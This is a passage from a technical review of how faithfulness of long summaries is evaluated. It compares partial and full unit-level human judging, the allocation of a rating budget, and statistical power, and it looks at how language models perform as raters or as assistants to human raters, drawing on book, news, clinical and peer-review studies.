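| Cost per summary, all three raters | $15 | $27 | $19 |

Judging every unit costs about 80 percent more than whole-summary ratings. Judging half the units costs only 31 percent less than judging all of them, because raters still have to read the story and the first units take longer to judge. With only one summary per story, the saving would fall to 17 percent.

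Unit-level judgment probably takes longer than budgeted. Krishna and colleagues report median times, but the total depends on the mean, which is usually higher because a few units take very long to check. If the later units took 60 seconds on average, judging all units would take another 52 hours. The budget also assumes that raters start slowly only once per story. Starting slowly on each new summary would add 31 hours.

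Partial judging saves more when reading makes up less of the cost. Kim and colleagues paid nothing for reading, so judging half the claims might have saved them nearly half of their $5,200. If raters instead had to spend 12 hours reading a novel and then needed only 41 seconds to judge each unit, judging half the units in three summaries would save about 3 percent of their time.

### Krishna and colleagues' test of partial judging

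To find out how much accuracy partial judging loses, Krishna and colleagues reused the judgments of raters who had judged every unit. They randomly selected between 10 and 90 percent of each summary's units and recalculated the scores from those alone. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the resulting rankings of the summaries with the ranking based on all the units.

Their measure of similarity was Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of summaries keep their order:

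$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reverse order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

With half of the units judged, Kendall's τ was between 0.78 and 0.89. If there are no ties, this means 5 to 11 percent of pairs changed order. The paper's abstract gives only the τ of 0.89.

Some of this similarity arises because the full score includes the verdicts in the half sample. Even if every verdict were random, τ would be about 0.5. The measured values are well above that, so half of the units captured most of the differences between these summaries. But the summaries differed greatly in quality, which made them easy to rank.

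Judging half of the units also raised the standard deviation between raters' scores by 30 to 40 percent. Applied to the averages for full judging, this has different consequences for the two datasets:

| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | All units | Half the units, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 | 8.8–9.5 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 | 9.5–10.2 |
| PubMed, limited copying | 11.7 | 9.3 | 12.1–13.0 |

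For the stories, unit scores remained steadier than whole-summary ratings however few units Krishna and colleagues sampled. For the articles, whole-summary ratings were steadier when 30 percent of the units (about six per summary) or fewer were sampled. The estimates in the table suggest that, for models that couldn't copy freely, unit-level judgment may already lose its advantage when half the units are sampled.

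Bologna and colleagues ran a similar test on medical answers. Scores based on three sentences had a rank correlation above 0.8 with scores based on six, at about half the cost. For correctness, they also varied less between physicians than whole-answer ratings did. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because random verdicts would have produced a correlation of about 0.7 and nearly all of the sentences were correct.

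In both studies, the raters judged all of the units, and the researchers discarded some of the verdicts afterwards. Nobody measured how long raters take, or how well they judge, when given only half of the units. They might do worse, because checking the other half also teaches them about the source. Bologna and colleagues estimate the cost by assuming that judging half as many sentences takes half as long, which leaves out the time needed to read the question and answer.

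### Why each rater judges different units

Krishna and colleagues drew a separate random sample for each rater. In early trials, this gave scores closer to those from full judging than using the same sample for all raters.

Suppose 18 of a summary's 24 units are supported, so its correct score is 75. A rater who makes no mistakes but judges only 12 randomly chosen units will typically be off by about 9 points, because the sample may contain too many or too few unsupported units. If three such raters judge the same 12 units, they all make the same error, so averaging their scores doesn't help. If they judge separate random samples, their errors partly cancel out, and the average is typically off by only about 5 points. The three samples together also cover about 21 of the 24 units.

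Separate samples make agreement harder to measure. Any two raters will have only about 6 of the 24 units in common, and all three will share about 3, which leaves far fewer verdicts for calculating kappa. The raters' scores also differ partly because they judged different units, so a large spread no longer shows that they disagree.

### When a summary has only one error

Partial judging is least reliable when a summary has very few errors. If one unit out of 24 is false, a rater who judges half the units has a 50 percent chance of missing it. The chance that three raters with independent samples all miss it is $0.5^3$, or one in eight. The table gives the chance that a summary with false units appears flawless, assuming raters recognize every false unit they see.

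| False units out of 24 | One rater, or several with the same sample | Three raters with separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 24% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.1% |

Real raters also overlook errors in the units they judge. Suppose each rater recognizes two thirds of the false units, roughly the share suggested by the two books in FABLES that had two raters. A rater who judges half the units then finds a lone error one time in three, and three such raters all miss it 30 percent of the time. Two raters who judge every unit both miss it only 11 percent of the time. In the budget for 50 stories, they would take 135 hours, slightly less than the 141 hours for three raters who judge half. Dropping one rater is therefore better for finding errors in stories than having all three skip half the units. These figures assume that raters miss errors independently, so the real miss rates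 are probably higher.

Some studies count an error only if at least two of three raters reject the same unit, as *STORYSUMM* did. This rule doesn't suit partial judging. Even if raters recognized every error they saw, a lone false unit would go uncounted half of the time, because fewer than two of them would have it in their sample.

Krishna and colleagues acknowledged that partial judging might not work well for summaries with few errors, but they considered this unimportant because the models of the time made so many. The limitation matters more now that newer models make fewer errors. In Kim and colleagues' study, raters marked only 2.1 percent of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries as unfaithful and another 6.7 percent as only partly supported. With about 23 claims per summary, that is about one unfaithful claim and three partly supported claims in every two summaries. Claude 3 Opus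 dates from early 2024, and no one seems to have tested partial judging on long summaries by current models.

When errors are this rare, partial judging can't reliably rank individual summaries. A summary with one false unit out of 24 should score 96, but a rater who judges half of its units will give it either 100 or 92. Either way, the score is off by 4 points, which is as large as the difference between a summary with one false unit and a flawless one.

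Partial judging affects a system's average score less than the scores of individual summaries, because scores that are too high and too low balance out over many summaries. However, the measured share of flawless summaries will be too high. If each of 100 summaries had exactly one false unit, a single rater who judged half the units would find no errors in about 50 of them.

### Dividing a fixed budget

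With a fixed number of hours, a researcher can have people judge more sources, assign more raters to each source, or have each rater judge more units. The best choice depends on what causes the uncertainty in the results. For the difference between two systems' average scores, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{A} + \frac{2\sigma_u^2}{D\,R\,m}$$

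Here *D* is the number of sources, *A* is the number of distinct raters in the study, *R* is the number of raters per source, and *m* is the number of units that each rater judges per summary. The first term reflects that one system may be better on some sources and worse on others. The second reflects that some people prefer one system's style. The third is the noise in individual verdicts. The formula slightly overstates the third term when raters judge every unit, because the units they see are then not chosen at random.

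Judging more units reduces only the last term, which is usually small because a study contains thousands of verdicts. The example below uses invented values. The difference between two systems has a standard deviation of 15 points across stories and 5 across raters, and a single verdict has a standard deviation of 30. Each design takes about 203 hours. The last column shows the smallest true difference that each design has an 80 percent chance of detecting, a chance called its statistical power.

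| Stories | Raters per story | Units judged per summary | People in the study | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 24 | 3 | 10.2 points |
| 50 | 3 | 24 | 15 | 7.2 points |
| 72 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 6.6 points |
| 150 | 1 | 24 | 15 | 5.4 points |
| 216 | 1 | 12 | 15 | 5.2 points |

Dividing the work among 15 people instead of 3 helps considerably, although recruiting and training them costs extra. Using 150 stories with one rater each, instead of 50 with three each, also helps and takes no more reading time, since both require 150 readings. Once each story has only one rater, judging half the units to make room for more stories adds little.

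Steen and Markert reached a similar conclusion with real ratings of news summaries. From their data they drew smaller studies with equal numbers of judgments, some with several raters per summary and others with different documents for each rater. Average scores from the studies with separate documents were at least as close to the full results as those from the other studies, and usually closer. In simulations, the studies with separate documents also always had more statistical power. The raters judged coherence and repetition without reading the articles, but the result should also apply to faithfulness, because every rater has to read a source in both designs.

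Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, seem to give the opposite advice, recommending more raters per item. They simulated studies using the variation between raters and items in several large datasets. Under typical conditions, the most common design at a 2019 conference, three raters for each of 100 items, had too little power to detect differences between systems smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when ratings varied little, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took 10 or more ratings per item.

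The two recommendations are compatible because Card and colleagues' example adds ratings to the same 100 items, which makes the study more expensive, while Steen and Markert asked how to use a fixed number of judgments. If only 100 suitable documents exist, adding raters is the only way to get more ratings, but if more documents are available, it is better to have those rated instead.

Differences between good systems are often smaller than these studies can detect. In the 2026 comparison of human and model summaries by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, the narrowest human lead was 0.17 on a five-point scale, or about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues grouped pairs of news summarizers by the difference in their ROUGE scores. For pairs one to two points apart, a study with 100 documents had a power of about 0.20, and one with 500 had about 0.50. Studies with the usual 50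 to 100 documents reached 0.80 only for differences of more than five points. Checking single facts gave more power than scoring a summary's overall similarity to the reference from 1 to 5.

Research on more subjective tasks favors many more raters. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons of two models based on human labels for tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic. About 1,000 labels were enough for every dataset on at least one measure, but almost always with more than 10 raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that the best way to divide labels between items and raters depends on the measure. For a measure that compares average scores, at least 25 raters per item were needed even with 1,000 items.

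These numbers don't apply directly to faithfulness. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that many raters per item are useful for capturing the range of people's opinions, while more items are generally better for checking whether a model matches the majority. A faithfulness study is closer to the second case, because most units in a summary have a correct verdict. Many raters would be more useful for ambiguous units, or for coverage, where people disagree about what matters.

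The total number of raters matters in either case, because each rater's habits affect all of their ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compares simulations that include these habits with ones that ignore them. On one dataset of toxic comments, including them raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20. A study planned without accounting for rater habits is therefore likely to be too small.

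A small pilot study can replace the invented values in the formula with estimates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* describes this approach, known as generalizability theory. Researchers first estimate how much of the variation comes from each source, then calculate how many items and raters they need for a given reliability. Several raters in the pilot have to judge the same summaries, because otherwise researchers can't separate differences between raters from differences between documents.

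The main study also needs some overlap, because raters' agreement can't be measured if each story has only one rater. Assigning a second rater to 15 of the 150 stories would add about 20 hours, or 10 percent, and provide 1,080 units with two verdicts each. That is enough to calculate a rough kappa and estimate how many errors a single rater misses. Testing an automatic metric on individual summaries, or finding every error, requires several raters to judge every unit of every summary.

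## Language models as assistants to raters and as replacements

Researchers have started to give language models parts of the work to save raters' time. A model can split a summary into claims, suggest verdicts for a person to check, or rate the summary without a person's help.

| What the model does | Human time it saves | Errors it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the summary into claims | Preparing the units | Claims the summary doesn't make; statements lost in the split |
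| Suggests verdicts for a person to check | Searching the source for problems | False alarms the person accepts; errors the model misses and the person no longer looks for |
| Rates the summary alone | Nearly all reading and judging | The same kind of mistake in every summary |

### Preparing claims and checklists

Having a language model split summaries into claims saves the least time, because people still have to know the source and judge every claim. Kim and colleagues checked 100 random claims that GPT-4 had extracted from their book summaries against those summaries and found nothing added or changed. The true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or about 95 of their 3,158 claims. If a rater rejects a claim that was extracted wrongly, the summarizer's score drops because of a mistake made in the splitting.

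A model can save more time by writing the list that raters use to judge coverage. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians took an average of 17.7 minutes to write the criteria for judging the documentation of one case. At $100 an hour, each list cost about $29.50, while a model wrote one for 2 cents. But a model may leave off the list the same things that another model left out of the summary, and raters who check only the list would not notice those omissions.

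### How well models found false claims in 2024

Kim and colleagues also tested models as raters of claims about seven of their shorter books. Human readers had marked 654 of these claims as faithful and 69 as unfaithful. The test left out claims that readers had found partly supported or impossible to verify. For each claim, the model received the entire book, up to 125,000 tokens. Claude 3 Opus did best:

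| | Claude rejected | Claude accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human reader rejected | 41 | 28 |
| Human reader accepted | 31 | 623 |

Claude matched the human label on 92 percent of claims. That sounds impressive, but a program that accepted every claim would have matched 90 percent. F1 avoids this problem by ignoring the claims that both sides accepted. It combines precision (*P*), the share of the model's rejections that were right, with recall (*R*), the share of false claims that the model caught. Here precision is 41 out of 72, or 57 percent, and recall is 41 out of 69, or 59 percent:

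$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 41}{2 \times 41 + 31 + 28} \approx 0.58$$

The program that accepts everything would score 0.

An F1 of 0.58 was too low for Kim and colleagues to consider Claude a reliable rater. But human readers also disagree with each other. For the two books with a second reader, each reader rejected about two thirds of the claims the other rejected, for an F1 of about 0.67. This estimate comes from only about 10 shared rejections, and those readers also had to deal with partly supported claims. Claude was probably worse than a second human reader, but not by as much as it seems from the 0.58 alone.

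GPT-4 Turbo was worse at identifying false claims when it was given less of the book. Its F1 on false claims was 0.39 with the entire book, 0.25 with five passages that a search program had retrieved for each claim, and 0.26 with the quotations that human readers had chosen as evidence. The score with quotations was low because the model rejected many true claims. The quotations were often short and may have made sense only to someone who knew the rest of the book.

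Three quarters of the 28 false claims that Claude missed required indirect reasoning, compared with half of all the false claims that readers found. GPT-4 Turbo missed 24 of the 28, so using it as a second checker would have helped little.

### Error detection in 2026

Newer models do better on long texts, though the tests differ too much to measure the progress exactly. *LongNovel* tests whether models can tell accurate summaries of novels from flawed ones. The model scores each summary's consistency with the source, and a score below 3 out of 5 counts as a rejection. Half of the 600 test summaries contain errors. *LongNovel* reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed summaries rejected and the share of accurate ones accepted, so guessing gives 0.5.

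| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

*LongNovel* reports that performance declines as texts get longer, which is true of most of the models it tested, but DeepSeek-v4-flash did no worse at 100,000 tokens than at 16,000. The test included only 100 summaries at the longest length, so the model's score there has a wide confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.90. Letting three models vote was no better than using DeepSeek-v4-flash alone. The strongest models of late 2026 weren't in the test and may well do better.

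These scores look much higher than 0.58 partly because half of the summaries were flawed. DeepSeek-v4-flash caught about 83 percent of the flawed summaries at the longest length and wrongly rejected about 17 percent of the accurate ones, which gives an F1 of 0.83. With the same error rates on a set like the 723 book claims, where fewer than one in ten was false, it would catch 57 of the 69 false claims but also reject 111 true ones, which would lower its F1 to 0.48.

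False alarms are a recurring problem. Some models in *LongNovel* rejected accurate summaries because the wording differed from the source or a minor detail was missing. Others reported an error but gave a correction identical to the original sentence. In a 2025 study of four long-document datasets, Zhong and Litman also found that more advanced evaluators caught more of the errors in older systems' summaries but struggled with false alarms and with detecting errors at a detailed level.

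The labels in *LongNovel* also depend partly on models. For summaries with naturally occurring errors, two models scored each summary and a third made the final decision. Two of these three models, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, created the remaining errors by rewriting accurate summaries. People revised the test set, but a model rater may still have an advantage if it judges summaries the way the labeling models do.

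### Letting the model read selected sentences

A model that reads the whole source for every summary is slower and costs more. *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* proposed a shortcut in 2023, called "extract, then evaluate":

1. A program selects sentences from the source that match the summary, for example because they share many words with it.
2. It stops at a set length, such as 1,000 tokens, and puts the sentences back in their original order.
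3. GPT-4 rates the summary against this extract.

GPT-4's faithfulness scores correlated better with human scores when it read only the extract. The table shows the best result for each dataset.

| Dataset | Correlation, full document | Correlation, extract | Cost, full document | Cost, extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 0.51 | 0.85 | $0.14 | $0.04 |
| PubMed | 0.64 | 0.76 | $0.11 | $0.07 |
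| arXiv | 0.61 | 0.71 | $0.15 | $0.05 |
| GovReport | 0.33 | 0.62 | $0.10 | $0.09 |

*Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* attributes the improvement to the tendency of language models at the time to overlook information in the middle of a long text. Extracts of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens worked best. Shorter ones probably left out too much evidence, while longer ones contained more information that the model could overlook.

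There are two other likely reasons. GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens, so the researchers cut off the ends of longer documents. The government reports averaged 8,553 tokens, so GPT-4 often didn't see the last part, whereas an extract could include sentences from it. The researchers also tried dozens of combinations of length and selection method and reported the best one. With only 40 summaries each for SQuALITY and PubMed, some combinations would look good by luck. Luck can't explain everything, though, since shorter extracts generally did better.

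Extracts of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens failed for novels because they contain only about 1 percent of the text, whereas an extract of that length can contain a large part of the relevant evidence in a scientific article. Extracts are also better for checking faithfulness than coverage, because a program that looks for sentences resembling the summary is likely to miss whatever the summary left out.

Selecting passages doesn't seem to help current models much. *LongNovel* tried matching short pieces of each summary with passages from the source and accepting the summary only if every piece passed. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-5.2-chat's score barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.75, while DeepSeek-v3's fell from 0.67 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Checking more pieces makes a false alarm more likely, and one false alarm is enough to reject an accurate summary.

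### Physicians and models rating patient records

Hospitals already use models to summarize patient records, and some of the best comparisons between human and model raters come from medicine. For *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), seven physicians rated summaries of notes from three to five earlier visits. The notes had a median length of 2,971 words, similar to the PubMed articles. The physicians rated nine qualities on a form called PDSQI-9, including accuracy and thoroughness (similar to coverage).

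The five junior physicians took a median of 10.9 minutes per summary and the two senior ones 9.8, including reading the notes. At the 206 words per minute that Krishna and colleagues allowed for biomedical articles, reading alone would have taken about 14 minutes, so the physicians must have read faster or skimmed.

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave models the same form, notes and summaries as the physicians. They tested the models on 40 of the summaries and compared the median of seven runs with the physicians' median score. OpenAI's o3-mini came closest.

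| | Physicians | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Time per rating | About 10 minutes | 22 seconds |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.867 among physicians | 0.818 with the physicians' median |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.575 among physicians | 0.677 with the physicians' median |

The alpha for o3-mini compares two medians, which vary less than the single ratings behind the physicians' alpha, so its higher value doesn't mean that o3-mini was more reliable than a physician. The physicians' two figures describe the same level of agreement, because averaging five ratings that each have a reliability of 0.575 gives a reliability of about 0.87. The physicians' alpha for accuracy was only 0.394, so one physician's accuracy score is a weak standard for judging a model.

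Each run of o3-mini cost about 5 cents, so seven runs cost about 35 cents. Ten minutes of a physician's time costs about $17 at $100 an hour. The model was somewhat lenient, usually giving the same score as the physicians or one point more on the five-point scale. The intraclass correlation does not reflect this leniency because Croxford and colleagues used a version that measures only consistency. The correlation may also be high because the researchers produced some bad summaries by telling models to include errors.

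Models do well on tasks that require little interpretation. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models judged whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. Its verdicts had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority vote of seven physicians, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the jury wasn't clearly better than a physician. Checking whether a summary contains a given fact is much easier than checking the whole summary against a long record.

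Rare errors are harder for models to detect. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) compared verdicts by Gemini 3.1 Pro with clinician-verified labels for events in patient timelines. Kappa was 0.655. The published figures imply that the model matched about 97 percent of the labels, but only about 4 percent of the events were wrong. On those errors, agreement was 0.669 by a measure equivalent to F1. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58 on novels in 2024, but the material is too different for a direct comparison.

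Models may agree with human raters on one quality but not on another. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), models and clinicians rated texts about rare diseases. Their scores correlated at 0.34 to 0.39 for precision about timing but only about 0.12 for completeness. Raters can easily see whether a text gives exact ages, but to judge completeness they must know what the text should include. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five model raters matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends testing model raters separately on each criterion.

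### People who check a model's findings

A model can also assist raters rather than replace them, by pointing out possible errors for them to check. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a study of peer review, reports the largest gains. Its system extracts the claims in a research paper and checks them against other publications, the paper's derivations and its code. Reviewers get a report that links each claim to the evidence.

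Ten graduate students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 papers. Three different students reviewed each paper: one without help, one with a report from the coding agent Codex, and one with a FactReview report. The review times include reading the report and checking its evidence.

| | Issues found per paper | Minutes per paper | Issues per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 5.6 | 95.6 | 3.5 |
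| With Codex | 7.1 | 33.7 | 13 |
| With FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 | 23 |

FactReview's model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper and saved each reviewer about 71 minutes. But the study counted only issues on a reference list, so the averages don't show how often reviewers repeated false alarms from a report. Yue and colleagues built that list by having people correct and extend claims their own system had extracted, which may have favored the system.

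Reviewing a paper and checking a summary both involve reading a long document and looking for evidence for many separate claims. However, a reviewer also has to decide whether an experiment was fair or a result was new, which may require searching other publications. FactReview does that search for the reviewer, and without the search, it found 14.6 percentage points fewer of the known issues. A summary rater needs only the source, but has to judge every unit, while a reviewer can stop after listing the problems. Such a system would therefore probably save less time on summaries.

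Data from Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of how much time assistance could save. Their readers judged 723 claims about books at about 5.4 minutes each, which took about 65 hours in total. Checking only the 72 claims that Claude rejected would have taken about 6.5 hours. The readers could have corrected all 31 false alarms, but they would have missed the 28 false claims that Claude accepted. They would also still have needed to know the books.

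A person can look for errors the model missed, but this uses up some of the time saved. In a separate part of the peer-review study, Yue and colleagues found that FactReview's reports covered 77 percent of the confirmed issues that people had found unaided, so anyone who relied entirely on the reports would have missed the rest. Suggestions can also mislead. In *STORYSUMM*, the freelancers who saw GPT-4's suggestions wrongly rejected 15 faithful summaries. If the model cites a short passage for each suggestion, people can check it faster, as Guan's raters did with narrow citations.

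One way to reduce these risks is to have raters record their own verdicts before they see the model's. They would look for errors throughout the summary and use the model's verdicts only to recheck their own. This saves no time, but it could catch more errors and would be cheaper than hiring another person to read the source.

### When the human labels are wrong

Because human raters miss errors, testing a model against their labels counts some of its correct rejections as false alarms. Suppose a set of summaries contains 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. Human raters catch 67 of the false claims, miss 33, and make no other mistakes. A model that judges every claim correctly will appear to have made 33 false alarms, and its F1 will be 0.80. To score higher, it would have to accept some of the false claims that the raters missed.

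No one knows how many of Claude's 31 apparent false alarms on the book claims were real errors. If 10 of them were, its F1 would be 0.68 instead of 0.58. The true figure could also be lower than 0.58 if Claude and the readers missed many of the same errors, since those shared misses count as correct answers.

Human raters also mark errors that don't exist, and the crowd workers in the hotel study often did. Schmidtová and colleagues still used the workers' labels to test models, because they couldn't label enough text themselves. Measured against these labels, o3-mini missed most errors, but the few it marked were accurate. GPT-4o marked far more errors than people did and often gave nonsensical reasons, so poor human labels don't explain every disagreement between models and people.

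The most direct remedy is to have someone recheck the disagreements. Claude and the human readers disagreed on 59 of the 723 book claims, which would take about five hours to recheck at the readers' usual pace. The person rechecking them shouldn't know which verdict came from the model. Yue and colleagues took this precaution when they compared claims that people and their system had extracted from papers, pooling both sets and hiding each claim's source. In another check, participants accepted 85 percent of the problems that FactReview had reported and people had not. A test against the original human reviews would have counted these accepted problems as false alarms.

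Researchers can then add the confirmed errors to the labels, much as *STORYSUMM* merged the results of three checks. But if they review the findings of only one model, real errors that other models find will still count as false alarms. For a fair comparison, they need to check the findings of every model tested, and repeat this when they add a new one. Even then, the labels will omit errors that both people and models missed. Planted errors avoid this problem, but they may be easier to find than real ones.

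Another test is whether a model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Croxford and colleagues replaced one physician at a time with o3-mini and found no significant change in the group's agreement. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports that on complex reasoning tasks, models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. These results support using a model in place of one panel member, but they don't show that the panel is right. If a model became more accurate than the physicians, it could agree with them less.

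## Published guidelines and how far studies follow them

Two of the studies behind this evidence also give advice on planning ratings. Krishna and colleagues wanted consistent scores for long summaries at a manageable cost. *STORYSUMM* focuses on finding more errors, even at a higher cost.

### Advice for consistent scores

Krishna and colleagues make three recommendations for checking the faithfulness of summaries of 150 words or more:

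1. Have raters judge small units instead of the whole summary.
2. If judging every unit is too expensive, have raters judge a random share.
3. Tell raters to read the entire source and not to rely solely on hints.

The advice on small units applies only to faithfulness, and Krishna and colleagues warn that it may not hold for coverage or coherence. They also note that a different scale, interface, unit size or set of systems could change their results. For summaries of only a sentence or two, the choice of unit hardly matters.

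Partial judging saves money but makes raters' scores vary more, and it suits summaries with many errors.

The advice to read the whole source has the weakest support. It rests mainly on five raters' questionnaire answers, not on a comparison of full and partial reading. Krishna and colleagues didn't require their own unit raters to read the whole source, and instructed them to skim it or search for keywords if the hints didn't help. Hints remain useful when a summary is mostly correct and nearly copies the source.

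In an appendix, Krishna and colleagues recommend hiring freelancers or experts who know the subject, because crowd workers did poorly on their screening test.

### Advice for finding more errors

*STORYSUMM* makes four recommendations:

1. Use several rating procedures and several groups of raters.
2. Choose raters carefully, because some groups find far more errors than others.
3. Have raters judge sentences or claims when false alarms would be costly.
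4. When missed errors would be costly, add a procedure that finds as many as possible, such as showing raters a model's suggestions, and then filter out the false alarms.

The argument for using several procedures is that a single one makes summarizers look better than they are. *STORYSUMM* reports that its sentence-by-sentence raters found two thirds of the errors, but its own counts of unfaithful summaries (35 out of 60) give 58 percent. It also favors having raters mark and explain each error, so that someone else can check the errors and combine the lists.

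The claim that judging sentences avoids false alarms is harder to assess because the study doesn't provide an independent false-alarm rate for this procedure. The researchers accepted all of these raters' rejections, although they had earlier passed 11 of the 35 rejected summaries themselves.

This approach was affordable partly because the stories are short. Each of the three freelancers who judged sentences earned $100 for all 96 summaries, or about $3 per summary for the whole group. One group of three raters would spend a total of 75 minutes reading a SQuALITY story and 36 hours reading a novel. Three such groups would spend almost four hours and 108 hours, because each source would be read nine times. Using the same readers for several procedures would save most of this time, but they would probably repeat their misreadings in each one.

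### Where the advice conflicts

Both studies favor small units and advise against crowd workers, but they differ on what agreement between raters shows. Krishna and colleagues prefer the method with the smaller spread between raters. In *STORYSUMM*, however, the groups that agreed more found fewer errors. The freelancers who judged sentences agreed most and found the fewest unfaithful summaries, while the freelancers who were given a model's suggestions agreed least (kappa 0.23) and found the most. The two groups' kappas aren't strictly comparable, because one is for sentences and the other is for whole summaries.

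The guidelines also differ on help from models, though they discuss different kinds. Krishna and colleagues worry that hints, which point to likely evidence in the source, could bias raters. *STORYSUMM* found that suggestions, which point to possible errors in the summary, strongly influence raters, but still recommends them if someone checks the results.

Partial judging conflicts with the aim of finding every error, so which advice to follow depends on the purpose of the ratings. The table combines the two sets of advice with the evidence on how to spend a fixed budget.

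| Purpose | Units to judge | Raters | Rejected units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | All, or a random share if errors are common | Few per source, with many sources | Recheck a sample |
| Certifying that a summary is correct | All | Several, working separately, then a model's suggestions | Recheck every one |
| Building a test set | All | Several groups using different procedures | Recheck, and keep the original verdicts |

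Raters can miss many errors and still rank systems correctly if they miss the same share of each system's errors. If they overlook 40 percent, a system with 5 errors per 100 units appears to have 3, and one with 10 appears to have 6. The order can change if one system's errors are harder to notice. Suppose system A makes 4 obvious errors per 100 units and raters find 90 percent of them, while system B makes 5 subtle errors and raters find half. Raters will count 3.6 errors for A and 2.5 for B, and wrongly rank B first. A second group could reveal this problem by rechecking some summaries from each system.

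Certifying a single summary as faithful is much harder. In *STORYSUMM*, 25 of the 61 summaries (41 percent) that the sentence raters accepted were unfaithful according to the merged labels. The rate was 32 percent for both the researchers and the freelancers with suggestions. These rates are high partly because most of the summaries contained errors. If only one summary in ten were unfaithful, and raters still caught 58 percent of the unfaithful summaries and rejected no faithful ones, about 4 percent of the accepted summaries would be unfaithful.

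A single faithful-or-unfaithful label doesn't reliably show that a summary is free of errors, because raters often let a local error pass. Zhang and colleagues show in a simulation that this leniency can be hard to detect. Some of the simulated labels followed a lenient rule that passes a summary if at least half of its sentences are faithful, rather than a strict rule that requires every sentence to be faithful. For a benchmark whose summaries average 8.5 sentences, the labels correlated equally well with the strict rule and with the average of the sentence verdicts, even when 40 percent of the labels were lenient.

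When a test set's labels miss errors, a model rater can look as good as a person. *STORYSUMM* compared its researchers with GPT-4, which judged each summary claim by claim. Against the sentence raters' labels, the researchers' balanced accuracy was 69 percent and GPT-4's was 67 percent. Against the merged labels, the figures were 86 and 65 percent. Part of this second gap arises because the merged labels include every rejection the researchers made. *STORYSUMM* recommends using the merged labels but also reporting results for the ordinary ones, so that readers can see how much the choice matters.

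### Summarization papers from 2018 to 2022

Before giving their advice, Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers that tested summarizers on datasets with long summaries. Of these, 101 had no human evaluation, and another 17 had people rate only short summaries. Together, these 118 papers make up 73 percent of those surveyed. Their paper's introduction gives the count as 119, but only 118 is consistent with the 44 remaining papers.

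Those 44 papers often left out information that readers need to judge the ratings:

- 33 used several raters per summary, but only 12 reported agreement.
- 12 included any statistical analysis, although most studies covered fewer than 50 summaries.
- 9 provided the instructions or the rating interface.
- 2 released the raw ratings.
- 11 gave no details about the raters, and another 5 said only that they were native English speakers.

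Krishna and colleagues wanted to reuse whole-summary ratings of PubMed summaries in their own experiment, but none of the papers had published any. When they wrote to the researchers, some had lost access to the ratings and others couldn't share them for compliance reasons. Krishna and colleagues received only a few examples, so they had to pay for new ratings.

### Papers on long generated texts in 2024 and 2025

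A more recent survey, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covers summaries, dialogue, stories and other generated text. The researchers checked 284 papers with human evaluation, from six conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025, for 20 details. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16, but the median was 7. Only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20.

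| Detail | Papers that include it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people rated | 98% |
| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions for raters | 52% |
| Agreement | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Rating interface or its code | 28% |
| How the researchers ensured quality | 22% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

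The true situation is probably worse, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, even if it was inadequate. Their own paper shows how easily mistakes happen. Its sample paragraph, meant as a template for good reporting, puts agreement on yes-or-no questions at 73 percent with a kappa of 0.54, but the methods section gives 81 percent and 0.51.

The share of papers on long generated text that use human evaluation has also fallen. Mei and colleagues had language models sort 9,172 conference papers by topic and method. Their counts give the following shares:

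| Year | Papers on long generated text | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

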